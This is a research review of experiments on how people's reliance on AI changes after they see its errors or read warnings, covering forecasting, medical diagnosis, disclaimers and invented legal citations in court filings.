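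In a second experiment with 816 people, 47% chose to use the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, and 68% did when they could change them by up to 2 percentiles. So small a change can do little to correct a forecast that is off by 17.5 percentiles, so people apparently wanted some control more than they wanted to correct the errors. Those who could adjust the forecasts were more accurate on average, because more of them used the model.

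Chatbot users can usually see the AI's answer and change as much of it as they like. One group in the first experiment likewise saw each of the model's forecasts and could enter any number they wanted. Their forecasts were on average 8.2 percentiles from the model's, compared with 18.7 for people who made theirs without seeing it. They stayed this close even though they knew how large the model's errors tended to be. This improved their accuracy because the model forecast more accurately than they did, but staying close to a chatbot's answer could do harm when that answer is wrong.

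### Confident mistakes and repeated use

Mistakes damage trust more when the AI has expressed high confidence. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people play a betting game with a simulated question-answering system. In each of 60 rounds, participants saw a question, the system's answer and its stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then learned whether they were correct. The researchers made up the questions so that nobody could know the answers, which left the confidence score as the main clue.

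Normally the system was right 70% of the time and tended to state higher confidence when it was right. After 10 normal rounds, one group saw the system give five wrong answers in a row with high confidence. The remaining 45 rounds were normal. This group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents for people who saw only normal rounds. Correct answers given with low confidence also reduced bets, but by less.

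People stayed cautious for longer than was useful. When Dhuliawala and colleagues varied the number of confident errors, a single one did not significantly reduce bets. But people who saw five were still betting only 5.3 cents in the last 20 rounds, compared with 6.8 cents for people who saw none. By then they judged the answers correctly 90% of the time, almost as often as the other group (92%). A correct verdict won the stake and a wrong one lost it, so at 90% accuracy people gained an average of 0.8 cents for every cent they bet, and betting less cost them money. Groups that saw three, seven or nine confident errors judged the answers somewhat less accurately by the end, at 82% to 86%.

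Distrust also spread from one topic to another. When the confident errors were all in maths or all in trivia, people also bet less on the other topic, though the drop was a little over half as large. In the Berlin experiment, by contrast, people who had seen the aid miss alarms were no more careful about its diagnoses. If chatbot users react like the players in the betting game, their distrust would help protect them in areas where they have never noticed the chatbot make an error, but it would also make them doubt it where it is reliable.

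*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how errors affect people's willingness to pay for a generative AI tool. The researchers showed 577 US adults the tool's attempts at drawing 10 diagrams, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants could compare each attempt with a sketch of the intended diagram. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, and won 50 cents each time it succeeded. Under the bidding rules, participants did best by bidding what that chance was worth to them.

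| Errors seen in 10 attempts | Average bid | Value if the tool kept succeeding at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The last column is the success rate multiplied by 50 cents. More errors led to lower bids, as predicted, but a fivefold increase in errors lowered the average bid by only 6 cents, while the tool's value fell by 20 cents. People who saw the better tool undervalued it most. Some may have bid low because they had to write the tool's instructions themselves and doubted their own skill, and others may have disliked gambling.

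Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to discourage people from using the AI more than errors on hard ones, but found no significant difference. An AI that fails at something simple may therefore alarm users less than one might expect. The experiment measured use, so it doesn't show whether people who had seen more errors would have caught more errors.

### When nobody reveals the correct answer

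In all the experiments with visible errors, participants saw the correct answer or the intended result next to the mistake, which chatbot users seldom do. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by showing only some participants the correct answers.

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics and probability. People in a pilot study got 47% of the questions right, slightly worse than guessing. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an LLM for up to five minutes each and could change their answers. The researchers had instructed the LLM to argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. They used the fifth conversation to test how far people would follow the LLM.

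| LLM's record in earlier conversations | Persuaded people who saw the correct answers | Persuaded people who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

People learned quickly when they were shown the correct answers. When they weren't, an LLM that had always been wrong was at least as persuasive as one that had always been right, and Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. People with the always-wrong LLM received the same run of wrong advice whether or not they saw the answers, so the only difference was whether they found out it was wrong.

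The researchers also found that reliance was usually high at the start and fell only when people saw evidence of inaccuracy. This matches Logg's experiments, where people also started out with a favourable view of algorithms. In the last of the four experiments, where everyone saw the correct answers, LLMs persuaded people 83% of the time, while human advisers did so 65% of the time. People evidently don't always judge machines more harshly than humans, although these LLMs had been right at least half the time.

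Even with feedback, people did not get much better at judging individual arguments. In the first experiment, LLMs with a good record could still persuade people to abandon correct answers. Across all the experiments, LLMs were more persuasive when arguing for the truth only if participants were already very confident in their own answer. People had mostly learned how far to follow the LLM in general. Recognizing when an assistant is wrong matters more if it is usually right than if it is always wrong.

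### When visible errors reduce reliance

For errors to affect reliance, the most important condition is that people find out an answer was wrong soon enough to connect the error with the tool. Jones and colleagues varied this directly, and the effect of past errors disappeared without it. Errors also have a larger effect when there are several and the tool's answers were worded confidently. A single mistake may not be enough, as the betting game showed.

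People also need an alternative that seems about as good before they will drop an algorithm. The forecasters could bet on their own predictions with no extra effort, whereas the students who grew suspicious of LaCour's faulty calculator went on using it just as often. Finally, people are more likely to abandon a tool over its errors if they must accept or reject it as a whole. People who can edit a tool's output tend to keep using it, and the output influences what they write.

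Some uses of AI meet these conditions much better than others. A programmer who runs code from a chatbot may see it crash within seconds, can tell what caused the failure, and may be able to write the code without help. A person who asks about a drug's side effects may never learn that the answer left one out. The programmer will probably become more careful with code, but would have caught most of the errors that cause crashes anyway, and gets no such warning when code runs but gives a wrong result.

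It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. The betting game took less than seven minutes on average, and the business-school experiments took about 20. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that people often use real systems in bursts, and that longer gaps between uses might weaken both trust and mistrust.

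## Chatbot warnings and lessons on AI errors

Since chatbot users rarely see the correct answers, companies and teachers try to warn them about AI errors. They mostly give general warnings that the tool can be wrong, without saying where. A specific warning identifies the outputs or kinds of task that are most likely to be wrong. Researchers have tested both kinds, with lessons ranging from a one-line notice to a 20-hour course.

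### The standard notice

ChatGPT displays the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested whether this notice affects decisions. In the study, 186 fourth-year medical students read three short cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then read an argument, attributed to ChatGPT, for the diagnosis they hadn't chosen, and could change their answer. Students who saw the notice prominently displayed with the argument changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't see it.

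The result doesn't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The odds ratio for changing a diagnosis, with a notice versus without one, was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59). If students change their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without a notice, that interval allows for a rate of about 8% to 32% with one, so the notice could have roughly halved or doubled the influence of the advice.

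These students also gave the advice little weight to begin with. On a scale from 0 (ignoring advice) to 1 (adopting it fully), they averaged 0.15, half the 0.30 average in earlier research on advice-taking. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that a warning could hardly reduce their trust further. The researchers had also written every case to fit both diagnoses, so a student who switched had not accepted a wrong answer. The experiment therefore measured reliance in general, and a warning might work differently on people who are about to accept a clear error.

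In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested the same notice on people reading a misleading text. In the first of two experiments, 603 US adults read either an unrelated article or a one-sided case for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. ChatGPT had written the one-sided article, and the researchers had edited it. People who read the one-sided article agreed more with the theory afterwards than readers of the unrelated article. Adding the notice after the one-sided article made no significant difference to their agreement or their trust in AI.

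Many participants in both experiments had probably used ChatGPT before and seen the notice many times. If so, people in the groups without the notice also knew that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and the experiments tested the effect of a reminder. They are still a fair test of what the notice adds today, when most people have already heard about AI errors, but they don't measure how it affected users who first read it in 2023.

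### Explaining why AI makes mistakes

Spearing and colleagues also tested a fuller lesson, which they expected to do more. Before reading the misleading article, another group in the same experiment read a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems pick up biases from the human writing they learn from and sometimes produce falsehoods. This group trusted AI-generated information less than people who had read only the article, but the article influenced both groups' views about equally.

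In the second experiment, with 620 people, the researchers added fictitious experts, statistics and quotations to the article and lengthened the advance lesson to warn that AI tools invent such evidence. The lesson again lowered trust. Agreement with trickle-down economics was also lower, by a quarter of a standard deviation, but a difference that large would arise about 7% of the time even if the lesson had no effect on agreement. The first experiment gave fairly good evidence that a general lesson doesn't reduce the influence of a misleading text, but the second leaves open whether a more specific one reduces it slightly.

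A third group in the second experiment received no lesson but read a 77-word correction after the article, with a summary of the main criticisms of the theory and a notice that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading. The correction significantly reduced agreement, by 0.36 of a standard deviation. Its effect did not differ significantly from that of the advance lesson, so the experiment doesn't establish that correcting claims works better than warning about AI. Only people who received both the lesson and the correction ended up with views statistically indistinguishable from those of people who had never read the misleading arguments.

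Spearing and colleagues suggest that the lesson made people more sceptical of AI but did not teach them enough economics to see what was wrong with the arguments. The students with the faulty calculator had a similar difficulty. A correction supplies the missing knowledge, but only after somebody has found the error. The experiment also measured support for an economic theory, which people can favour for many reasons. It did not measure whether they believed the invented statistics.

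A lesson may have more effect on whether people consult a chatbot at all. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, by Ayre, Taba and colleagues, reports a trial with about 600 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. Some participants saw a short animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. All participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to ask it about various situations. For higher-risk situations, the average rating was 2.42 after the animation and 2.69 after the images, compared with 3.12 for people who had seen neither. The lessons did not change their intentions for lower-risk questions.

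That is a sensible pattern, but Ayre and colleagues measured only whether people intended to use the chatbot. Someone who watches the animation and still asks a high-risk question may be just as likely to accept a wrong answer.

Telling people that AI produced a text can also make them warier without making them better at spotting errors. Spearing and colleagues cite studies in which participants rated headlines as less accurate when they were labelled as AI-generated, whether or not the headlines were true.

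### A video and a course for doctors

Doctors have much more relevant knowledge than people reading about trickle-down economics, so a warning might help them more. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 92 radiologists, who each rated 15 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious the images look. A simulated AI system suggested a rating for each breast, and 8 of its 30 ratings were wrong. Before starting, one group watched a video in which experts described the pitfalls and limitations of medical AI. Other groups watched a video about its benefits, a video about both, or no video.

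The radiologists gave the correct rating 78% of the time when the AI was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. The videos made no significant difference. This pilot study averaged about 13 people per group, so it could have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Even a more persuasive video might not have improved accuracy, since radiologists who disagreed with the AI were wrong 70% of the time. To benefit from disagreeing more often, they would have had to do so in cases where the AI was wrong.

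A course gives people more time to learn how to do that. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

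Physicians who received only sound recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-listed diagnosis was correct 90.5% of the time in the group with sound advice and 76.1% of the time in the group with some flawed advice.

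Since only half of the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about twice the overall difference. If both groups did equally well on the three sound cases, the second group must have averaged 61.7% on the flawed ones (2 × 73.3 − 84.9), a drop of about 23 points, or 28 points using the adjusted difference. This is an inference, not a result the researchers reported. The drop would be smaller if noticing errors had made physicians doubt the sound recommendations too. For example, if that doubt had lowered their scores on the sound cases by five points, the unadjusted drop on the flawed ones would be about 18 points.

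The effect on physicians who read the advice may have been larger. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were unaffected, the average drop of 23 points implies a drop of about 33 points among those who consulted it.

Some of that drop may come from missing good advice rather than accepting bad advice, because the comparison group had correct recommendations for the same cases. Another trial gives some reason to think this part was small. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis (Sánchez, 2026), reports that the 50 physicians in that trial scored a median of 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it. If sound advice helped the physicians in Pakistan equally little, most of their loss came from following errors. But they used a different model on different cases, so sound advice may have helped them more.

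Training did not make the physicians in this trial immune to bad advice, but it may still have helped. As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Untrained physicians might also have lost 23 points on the flawed cases, or they might have lost 40. To measure any benefit, researchers would have to assign physicians to the course at random and give both groups the same mixture of right and wrong recommendations.

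*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) also had no comparison group without the teaching, but it did compare each student's answers before and after using AI. After a lecture on what AI can and can't do, 185 second-year medical students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, used a chatbot, then ranked them again. The rankings of 65 students became more accurate and those of 26 became less accurate. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. They noticed that the chatbot had changed their minds, but apparently couldn't tell whether their answers had improved.

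### How much experience protects doctors

Medical experience helps doctors recognise bad advice, but it doesn't protect them completely. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

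| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to give the right rating despite a wrong suggestion, but they still got most of these mammograms wrong. The study compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how well they would have done on the same images without AI. Sánchez also notes that the simulated system erred far more often than those in clinical use and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The radiologists might have been more careful with real patients, but they would also have seen errors less often.

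Experienced doctors did better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, an experiment in which nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel) that weren't there. Inexperienced readers judged these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false marks. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. The groups were tiny, but the task may also explain the difference. A specialist can look at the spot the AI has marked and see whether anything is there. Sánchez argues that such marks take little effort to check, whereas checking a complete diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently.

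People find it harder to notice what the AI has left out. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, 10 breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI's prompts. Similarly, good writers caught fewer of the errors that Word's spelling checker missed when they used the checker than when they worked without it.

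Doctors can also recognise what an image shows and still act on the AI's mistake. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* compared how trainee doctors in a simulation categorised breast images with what they recommended for the patient. In 19.4% of the cases that they categorised correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, the trainees changed their recommendation to follow the estimate. A lesson on how to spot AI errors would not have been enough in those cases, because the trainees had already read the image correctly.

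The problem may not be unique to AI, either. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from AI or a human expert. Teaching doctors to distrust AI might do little to reduce a general tendency to defer to advice when they are unsure.

It could also deprive patients of the benefits of good AI. In a Swedish screening trial with 105,934 women, which Sánchez considers strong evidence, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. In the trial where GPT-4 barely helped the 50 physicians, the model alone scored 92%, so the physicians could have gained a good deal by making better use of its advice.

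### A reminder with every answer

General warnings seem to have more effect on people who follow AI more readily than Kıyak's medical students did. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) recruited 400 US adults to answer two hard reasoning questions from the law-school admission test (LSAT) and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered each question, saw GPT-4o's advice and answered again, earning a small bonus for accuracy. Half the advice on the LSAT questions was wrong.

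Bo and colleagues showed one group GPT-4o's advice unchanged. For a second group, they added a sentence to every answer reminding people to verify it because the AI might not know their full situation. For a third group, they highlighted the words for which the model's uncertainty was highest. A fourth group received an argument without a stated conclusion and had to work out which answer it supported. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer on the LSAT questions when it differed from their own. The last column gives d′, the measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, calculated from the two percentages.

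| Form of the advice | Followed wrong advice | Followed right advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 56% | 66% | 0.26 |
| With a reminder to verify | 44% | 71% | 0.70 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 52% | 0.36 |
| With the answer left implicit | 37% | 58% | 0.53 |

With the reminder, people followed less of the wrong advice and no less of the right advice, which is the pattern that would fully confirm the prediction. Highlighting and implicit answers reduced overreliance even more, but people also seemed to reject more good advice. Underreliance rose from 34% to 48% with highlighting and to 42% with implicit answers, although either increase could be due to chance.

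The evidence that the reminder worked is weaker than the table suggests. Bo and colleagues measured success as the ratio of following right advice to following wrong advice. Chance alone would produce an improvement in that ratio at least as large as theirs 4% of the time, and they made 12 such comparisons across the two tasks, so one result of that strength is not surprising. They also used only two LSAT questions. None of the changes to the advice significantly improved the accuracy of people's final answers.

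On the jars, the reminder's effect looked more like general caution. Among people whose estimate differed from the AI's, the share who almost completely adopted bad advice fell from 32% to 21%. The share for good advice also fell, from 47% to 39%, though that drop could be due to chance. Other changes to the advice clearly increased underreliance. With highlighting, the share who almost completely adopted good advice fell to 30%. When the advice left out the final calculation, 33% of people didn't move towards good advice at all, compared with 9% of those who saw the full advice.

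Bo and colleagues asked participants not to consult outside sources, so people who read the reminder could reconsider the advice but not check it. The reminder may help more when people can look things up, but its effect may also fade with repetition. Each participant saw it only four times, and the researchers suspect that regular users would learn to ignore a sentence that appears under every answer, whether or not the answer is correct. They expect the reminder to work best for new users or in short interactions, and they cite a classroom study in which a similar reminder reduced students' reliance on incorrect guidance.

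The contrast with the medical students is consistent with Kıyak's explanation. People in Bo's first group followed more than half of the advice that contradicted them, whereas Kıyak's students followed about 15%, so a warning had much more reliance to reduce in Bo's experiment. But the experiments also differed in their participants, their tasks and the wording of the reminder, so they can't show whether the explanation is right.

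### Whether disclaimers can raise confidence

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) claims that disclaimers can even create overconfidence, because readers take them as a sign that the AI is honest and aware of its limits. In the experiment, 52 people rated a total of 378 short passages on finance, health and AI. Some passages had no disclaimer, while others had one in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top.

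The claim rests on written comments, such as one person's remark that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations. The ratings do not support it, because the disclaimer's position did not significantly affect how much people said it had influenced them. People rated that influence 3.26 out of 5 on average with a banner and 3.12 with no disclaimer, so it is doubtful that the question measured the influence of disclaimers. Todkar also didn't test whether people accepted false statements, which would be needed to show that they were overconfident.

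Larger experiments found no sign that disclaimers raise confidence on average. The notice that Spearing and colleagues tested did not significantly change trust. In Bo's experiment, people who received the advice unchanged gave it the highest ratings for accuracy, helpfulness, and making them feel confident.

Bo and colleagues found that, across all four groups, participants' confidence in their LSAT answers rose more when they had wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than when they had made the right choice. Among those who followed the advice, only the reminder group's confidence rose significantly less when the advice was wrong. If that result holds up, a disclaimer can make people's confidence more accurate, though some people may still find the disclaimer reassuring.

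### Telling users where the AI fails

In principle, a specific warning can be much more valuable than a general one. Suppose a chatbot gets 5 of 100 answers wrong, and 4 of the errors are among the 10 answers that cite a source. As in the earlier example, accepting an error costs $200, and a $5 check finds 80% of errors. Someone who knows only the overall error rate can't tell which answers to check. Checking all 100 would cost $500 and prevent an expected loss of $800, for a net gain of $300. With a warning that most errors are in answers that cite a source, the same person could check just those 10 for $50 and prevent an expected loss of $640, for a net gain of $590.

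*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested such warnings with 225 people recruited online. Participants had to recognise fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some had an AI's suggestions, and some also saw a note whenever the AI was unreliable on that type of item. For example, they might read that the model was 20% accurate for this type of review or confused two kinds of bird 80% of the time. Each person judged 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items but only 3 of the 10 from its weak areas.

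The notes helped most clearly with two species of woodpecker that the AI often mixed up. People who saw only the AI's suggestions identified these birds significantly less accurately than people working alone, and adding the notes eliminated this gap. The notes made no significant difference in the AI's other five weak areas (there were two in each task). Across all 30 items, people with the notes did significantly better than people without AI on the reviews and the birds, but not significantly better than people with AI alone on any task. With only about 25 people in each group, Cabrera and colleagues could easily have missed smaller benefits.

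On the hotel reviews, even a very specific warning did not make participants significantly more accurate. It told them that the AI was right about a certain type of review only 20% of the time. Since a review is either genuine or fake, they could have been right about 80% of those reviews by choosing the opposite of the AI's answer. Cabrera and colleagues think that people did not know whether to overrule the AI because they could not judge the reviews well themselves. With the woodpeckers, they could see the difference in the photograph. Participants with the notes improved at the review task by about 0.6 percentage points per review, so they may have needed practice to use the information.

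The notes did not significantly affect how much people trusted the AI or how helpful they found it. People accepted fewer errors with the woodpeckers even though their trust did not fall. Spearing's advance lesson did lower trust, but it did not clearly reduce the influence of the misleading article. A company that judged its warnings by surveying users' trust would probably have preferred the lesson.

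A warning can be even more specific if it applies to a single answer. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, followed up the earlier trial by testing 72 physicians trained in AI. Each diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three cases contained planted errors. Part of the problem with the earlier design was that nothing showed physicians which recommendations to doubt. The researchers therefore had three other LLMs rate how accurate each recommendation was likely to be, and showed one group these ratings with a coloured traffic light. They also told this group how well ChatGPT performs on a benchmark.

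Physicians with this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups had taken AI training, so the information helped beyond any effect of the training. Physicians received the benchmark figure and the ratings together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. The overall score also doesn't show whether physicians rejected more bad advice, accepted more good advice or did both. Physicians may also come to rely on the traffic light itself, which could mislead them when all the models make the same mistake.

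Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies and likewise found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. They consider information about where AI tends to fail more promising. They credit Cabrera's notes with improving error detection and appropriate reliance across three tasks, which is more than the results show, but they are right to call the evidence limited. They point out that no study they reviewed compared how people treat error-prone and safer kinds of content in the same experiment, and only two examined scepticism directly. Researchers usually record whether people followed the AI, so when a warning fails, they often can't tell whether people ignored the warning, didn't check, or checked and missed the error.

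Specific warnings also require someone to know where the tool fails. Cabrera and colleagues chose the AI's weak areas themselves, and Qazi and colleagues planted the errors. The developer of a bird-identification app can test it on each species, but people ask a general-purpose chatbot about almost anything, and its weak areas can change with each new model. Highlighting uncertain words doesn't require a list of weak areas, but the uncertainty may only reflect harmless choices of phrasing. Bo and colleagues did not explain this to participants, who became more hesitant about good advice as well as bad.

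## Invented citations in court filings after 2023

Court filings seem a good place to test whether public awareness of AI errors reduces overreliance. Since June 2023, lawyers have had ample opportunity to hear an unusually specific warning, that chatbots invent court cases, and they can quickly check whether a case exists. But the available figures count only the filings in which lawyers failed to catch invented cases.

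In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline in Manhattan federal court, the claimant's lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court and the airline's lawyers challenged the citations, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. On June 22, 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. The case served as a warning and made news around the world. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compares the case's name to the bogeyman's and reports that other courts had cited the decision at least 265 times by June 2026.

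Many more warnings followed. Judges issued standing orders on the use of AI by anyone appearing before them, and bar associations offered courses. In July 2024 the American Bar Association published a formal ethics opinion on generative AI. In May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify in their filings that the authorities they cite exist. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports similar proposals in California and Texas. One judge fined a lawyer $1,000, ordered him to take a three-hour course and wrote that ignorance of the risks was "no longer an excuse", according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

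### What the database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began collecting decisions about hallucinated material in April 2025. His database has grown quickly.

| Date | Cases listed |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | 116 |
| Late December 2025 | About 712 |
| Late January 2026 | 912 |
| April 2026 | 1,352 |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 |
| November 23, 2026 | 2,334 |

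Courts issued about 90% of the 712 decisions in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The latest figure comes from Robert's interview with Charlotin, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

To be included in Charlotin's database, a decision must discuss the use of AI in more than a passing reference, and the court must normally have found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated content. Charlotin leaves out mere allegations, apart from some cases he includes at his discretion. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries in October 2026. It found that 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers, with one entry in both groups. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction. In many of the others, the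 court just issued a warning.

The database misses false citations that nobody noticed or that courts handled without a written decision. It also covers the United States better than other countries, because American court records are easier to obtain. Vaquill calls the database "a harvest, not a census" and warns that it can't supply an error rate. The barrister Matthew Lee makes the same point about his British collection in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). For published decisions, however, the American count seems about right. In early June 2026, Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases, while the legal databases Lexis and Westlaw had put warning notices on 889 and 797 decisions, respectively.

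The count also depends on how hard people look. Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and entries from January 2026 repeatedly credit the same volunteer. One of those entries concerns a brief that the court had not checked for hallucinations, in which Charlotin's own citation-checking software found at least two. Judges and opposing lawyers have also had more reason to look up unfamiliar cases since *Mata*, so the publicity may have increased the number of recorded errors.

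### How cases can multiply while the error rate falls

Researchers studying gene names in Excel could divide the number of damaged papers by the number of papers with gene lists. Nobody can yet do the same for court filings. The following invented figures show how much the missing number matters.

| | First year | Two years later, same error rate | Two years later, lower error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
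| AI-assisted filings | 10,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Share with an invented citation | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Filings with an invented citation | 200 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Share of those that courts write about | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Recorded cases | 10 | 100 | 100 |

Recorded cases rise tenfold in both versions of the later year, even though filers are no more error-prone than before in one version and only half as error-prone in the other. To settle the matter, researchers would need to know the share of AI-assisted filings that contain an invented citation. To estimate that share, they would have to look up every citation in a random sample of filings, whether or not a judge had complained.

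Even the share of filings that contain an invented citation would not measure overreliance, because it also depends on how often the tools invent citations. Suppose a chatbot puts an invented citation in 20% of drafts and filers miss it in 10% of those drafts, so that 2% of filings contain one. If a better chatbot does so in only 4% of drafts but filers miss it in half of them, 2% of filings still contain one, even though overreliance has risen from 10% to 50%.

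ChatGPT's free default model made more citation errors in late 2025 than in mid-2024. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight models that had each been that default on 92 legal drafting prompts. Early models invented or garbled around 25% of their citations. The error rate was 1.23% for the best model from mid-2024 but 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. If errors were independent, a document with ten citations would have a 12% chance of containing at least one bad citation with the 2024 model and a 49% chance with GPT-5.1. Newer models also put more citations in each document. People could therefore have filed many more false citations in late 2025 than in mid-2024, even if they checked just as carefully.

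### How much AI use has grown

The closest thing to a count of AI-assisted filings comes from Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*. They ran a commercial AI-text detector on 200 federal civil complaints (the documents that open lawsuits) from each year between 2019 and 2026. Some were written by lawyers and some by people representing themselves. The table shows their results beside Vaquill's count of American cases involving lawyers.

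| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints flagged as containing AI text | 1.0% | 3.5% | 10.5% | 18.0% (early in the year) |
| Recorded cases involving lawyers | 4 | 14 | 207 | 361 (to October) |

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that AI-text detectors can wrongly flag human writing and miss paraphrased AI text, and that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite did not include legal documents. False flags seem to be a minor problem here, since the detector flagged only one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. It could still have missed paraphrased AI text, so the true shares may be higher.

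Between 2024 and 2025, recorded lawyer cases rose about fifteenfold, while the share of complaints flagged as AI-written tripled. The samples are small, but that share is unlikely to have risen more than about sevenfold, so more AI-written complaints probably don't explain the whole increase in cases. Better detection of cases must explain some of it, particularly as Charlotin started collecting them only in 2025 and may have missed earlier ones. The free models' higher error rate may also have contributed. But the detector would miss lawyers who asked a chatbot for precedents and wrote the text themselves, so lawyers' use of AI may have grown faster than the flagged share did. From 2025 to 2026 the growth rates were closer, with lawyer cases on course to roughly double and the flagged share up by 70%.

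Recorded cases are rare compared with the use of AI. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, counted about 37,800 federal civil filings per quarter after ChatGPT's release, excluding prisoners' petitions. If 10.5% of complaints contained AI text, there would have been about 16,000 such complaints in 2025, compared with 1,492 recorded American cases from all courts and years. Charlotin told Robert that he didn't think there were "that many cases, all things considered". Most AI-assisted filings may well contain no invented cases, but the comparison can't show whether so few are recorded because people checked the filings, the AI made no mistakes or nobody noticed the mistakes.

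### The decline during 2026

The number of cases has recently started to fall. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. AI use was probably still growing. A Law360 survey cited in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) found that 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

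Some of the fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. At the end of December 2025 he had listed only 712, about a quarter fewer than he now has from that period. He has had almost two months to add cases to the third-quarter figure, but if it is still 19% short, there has been no decline since the first quarter.

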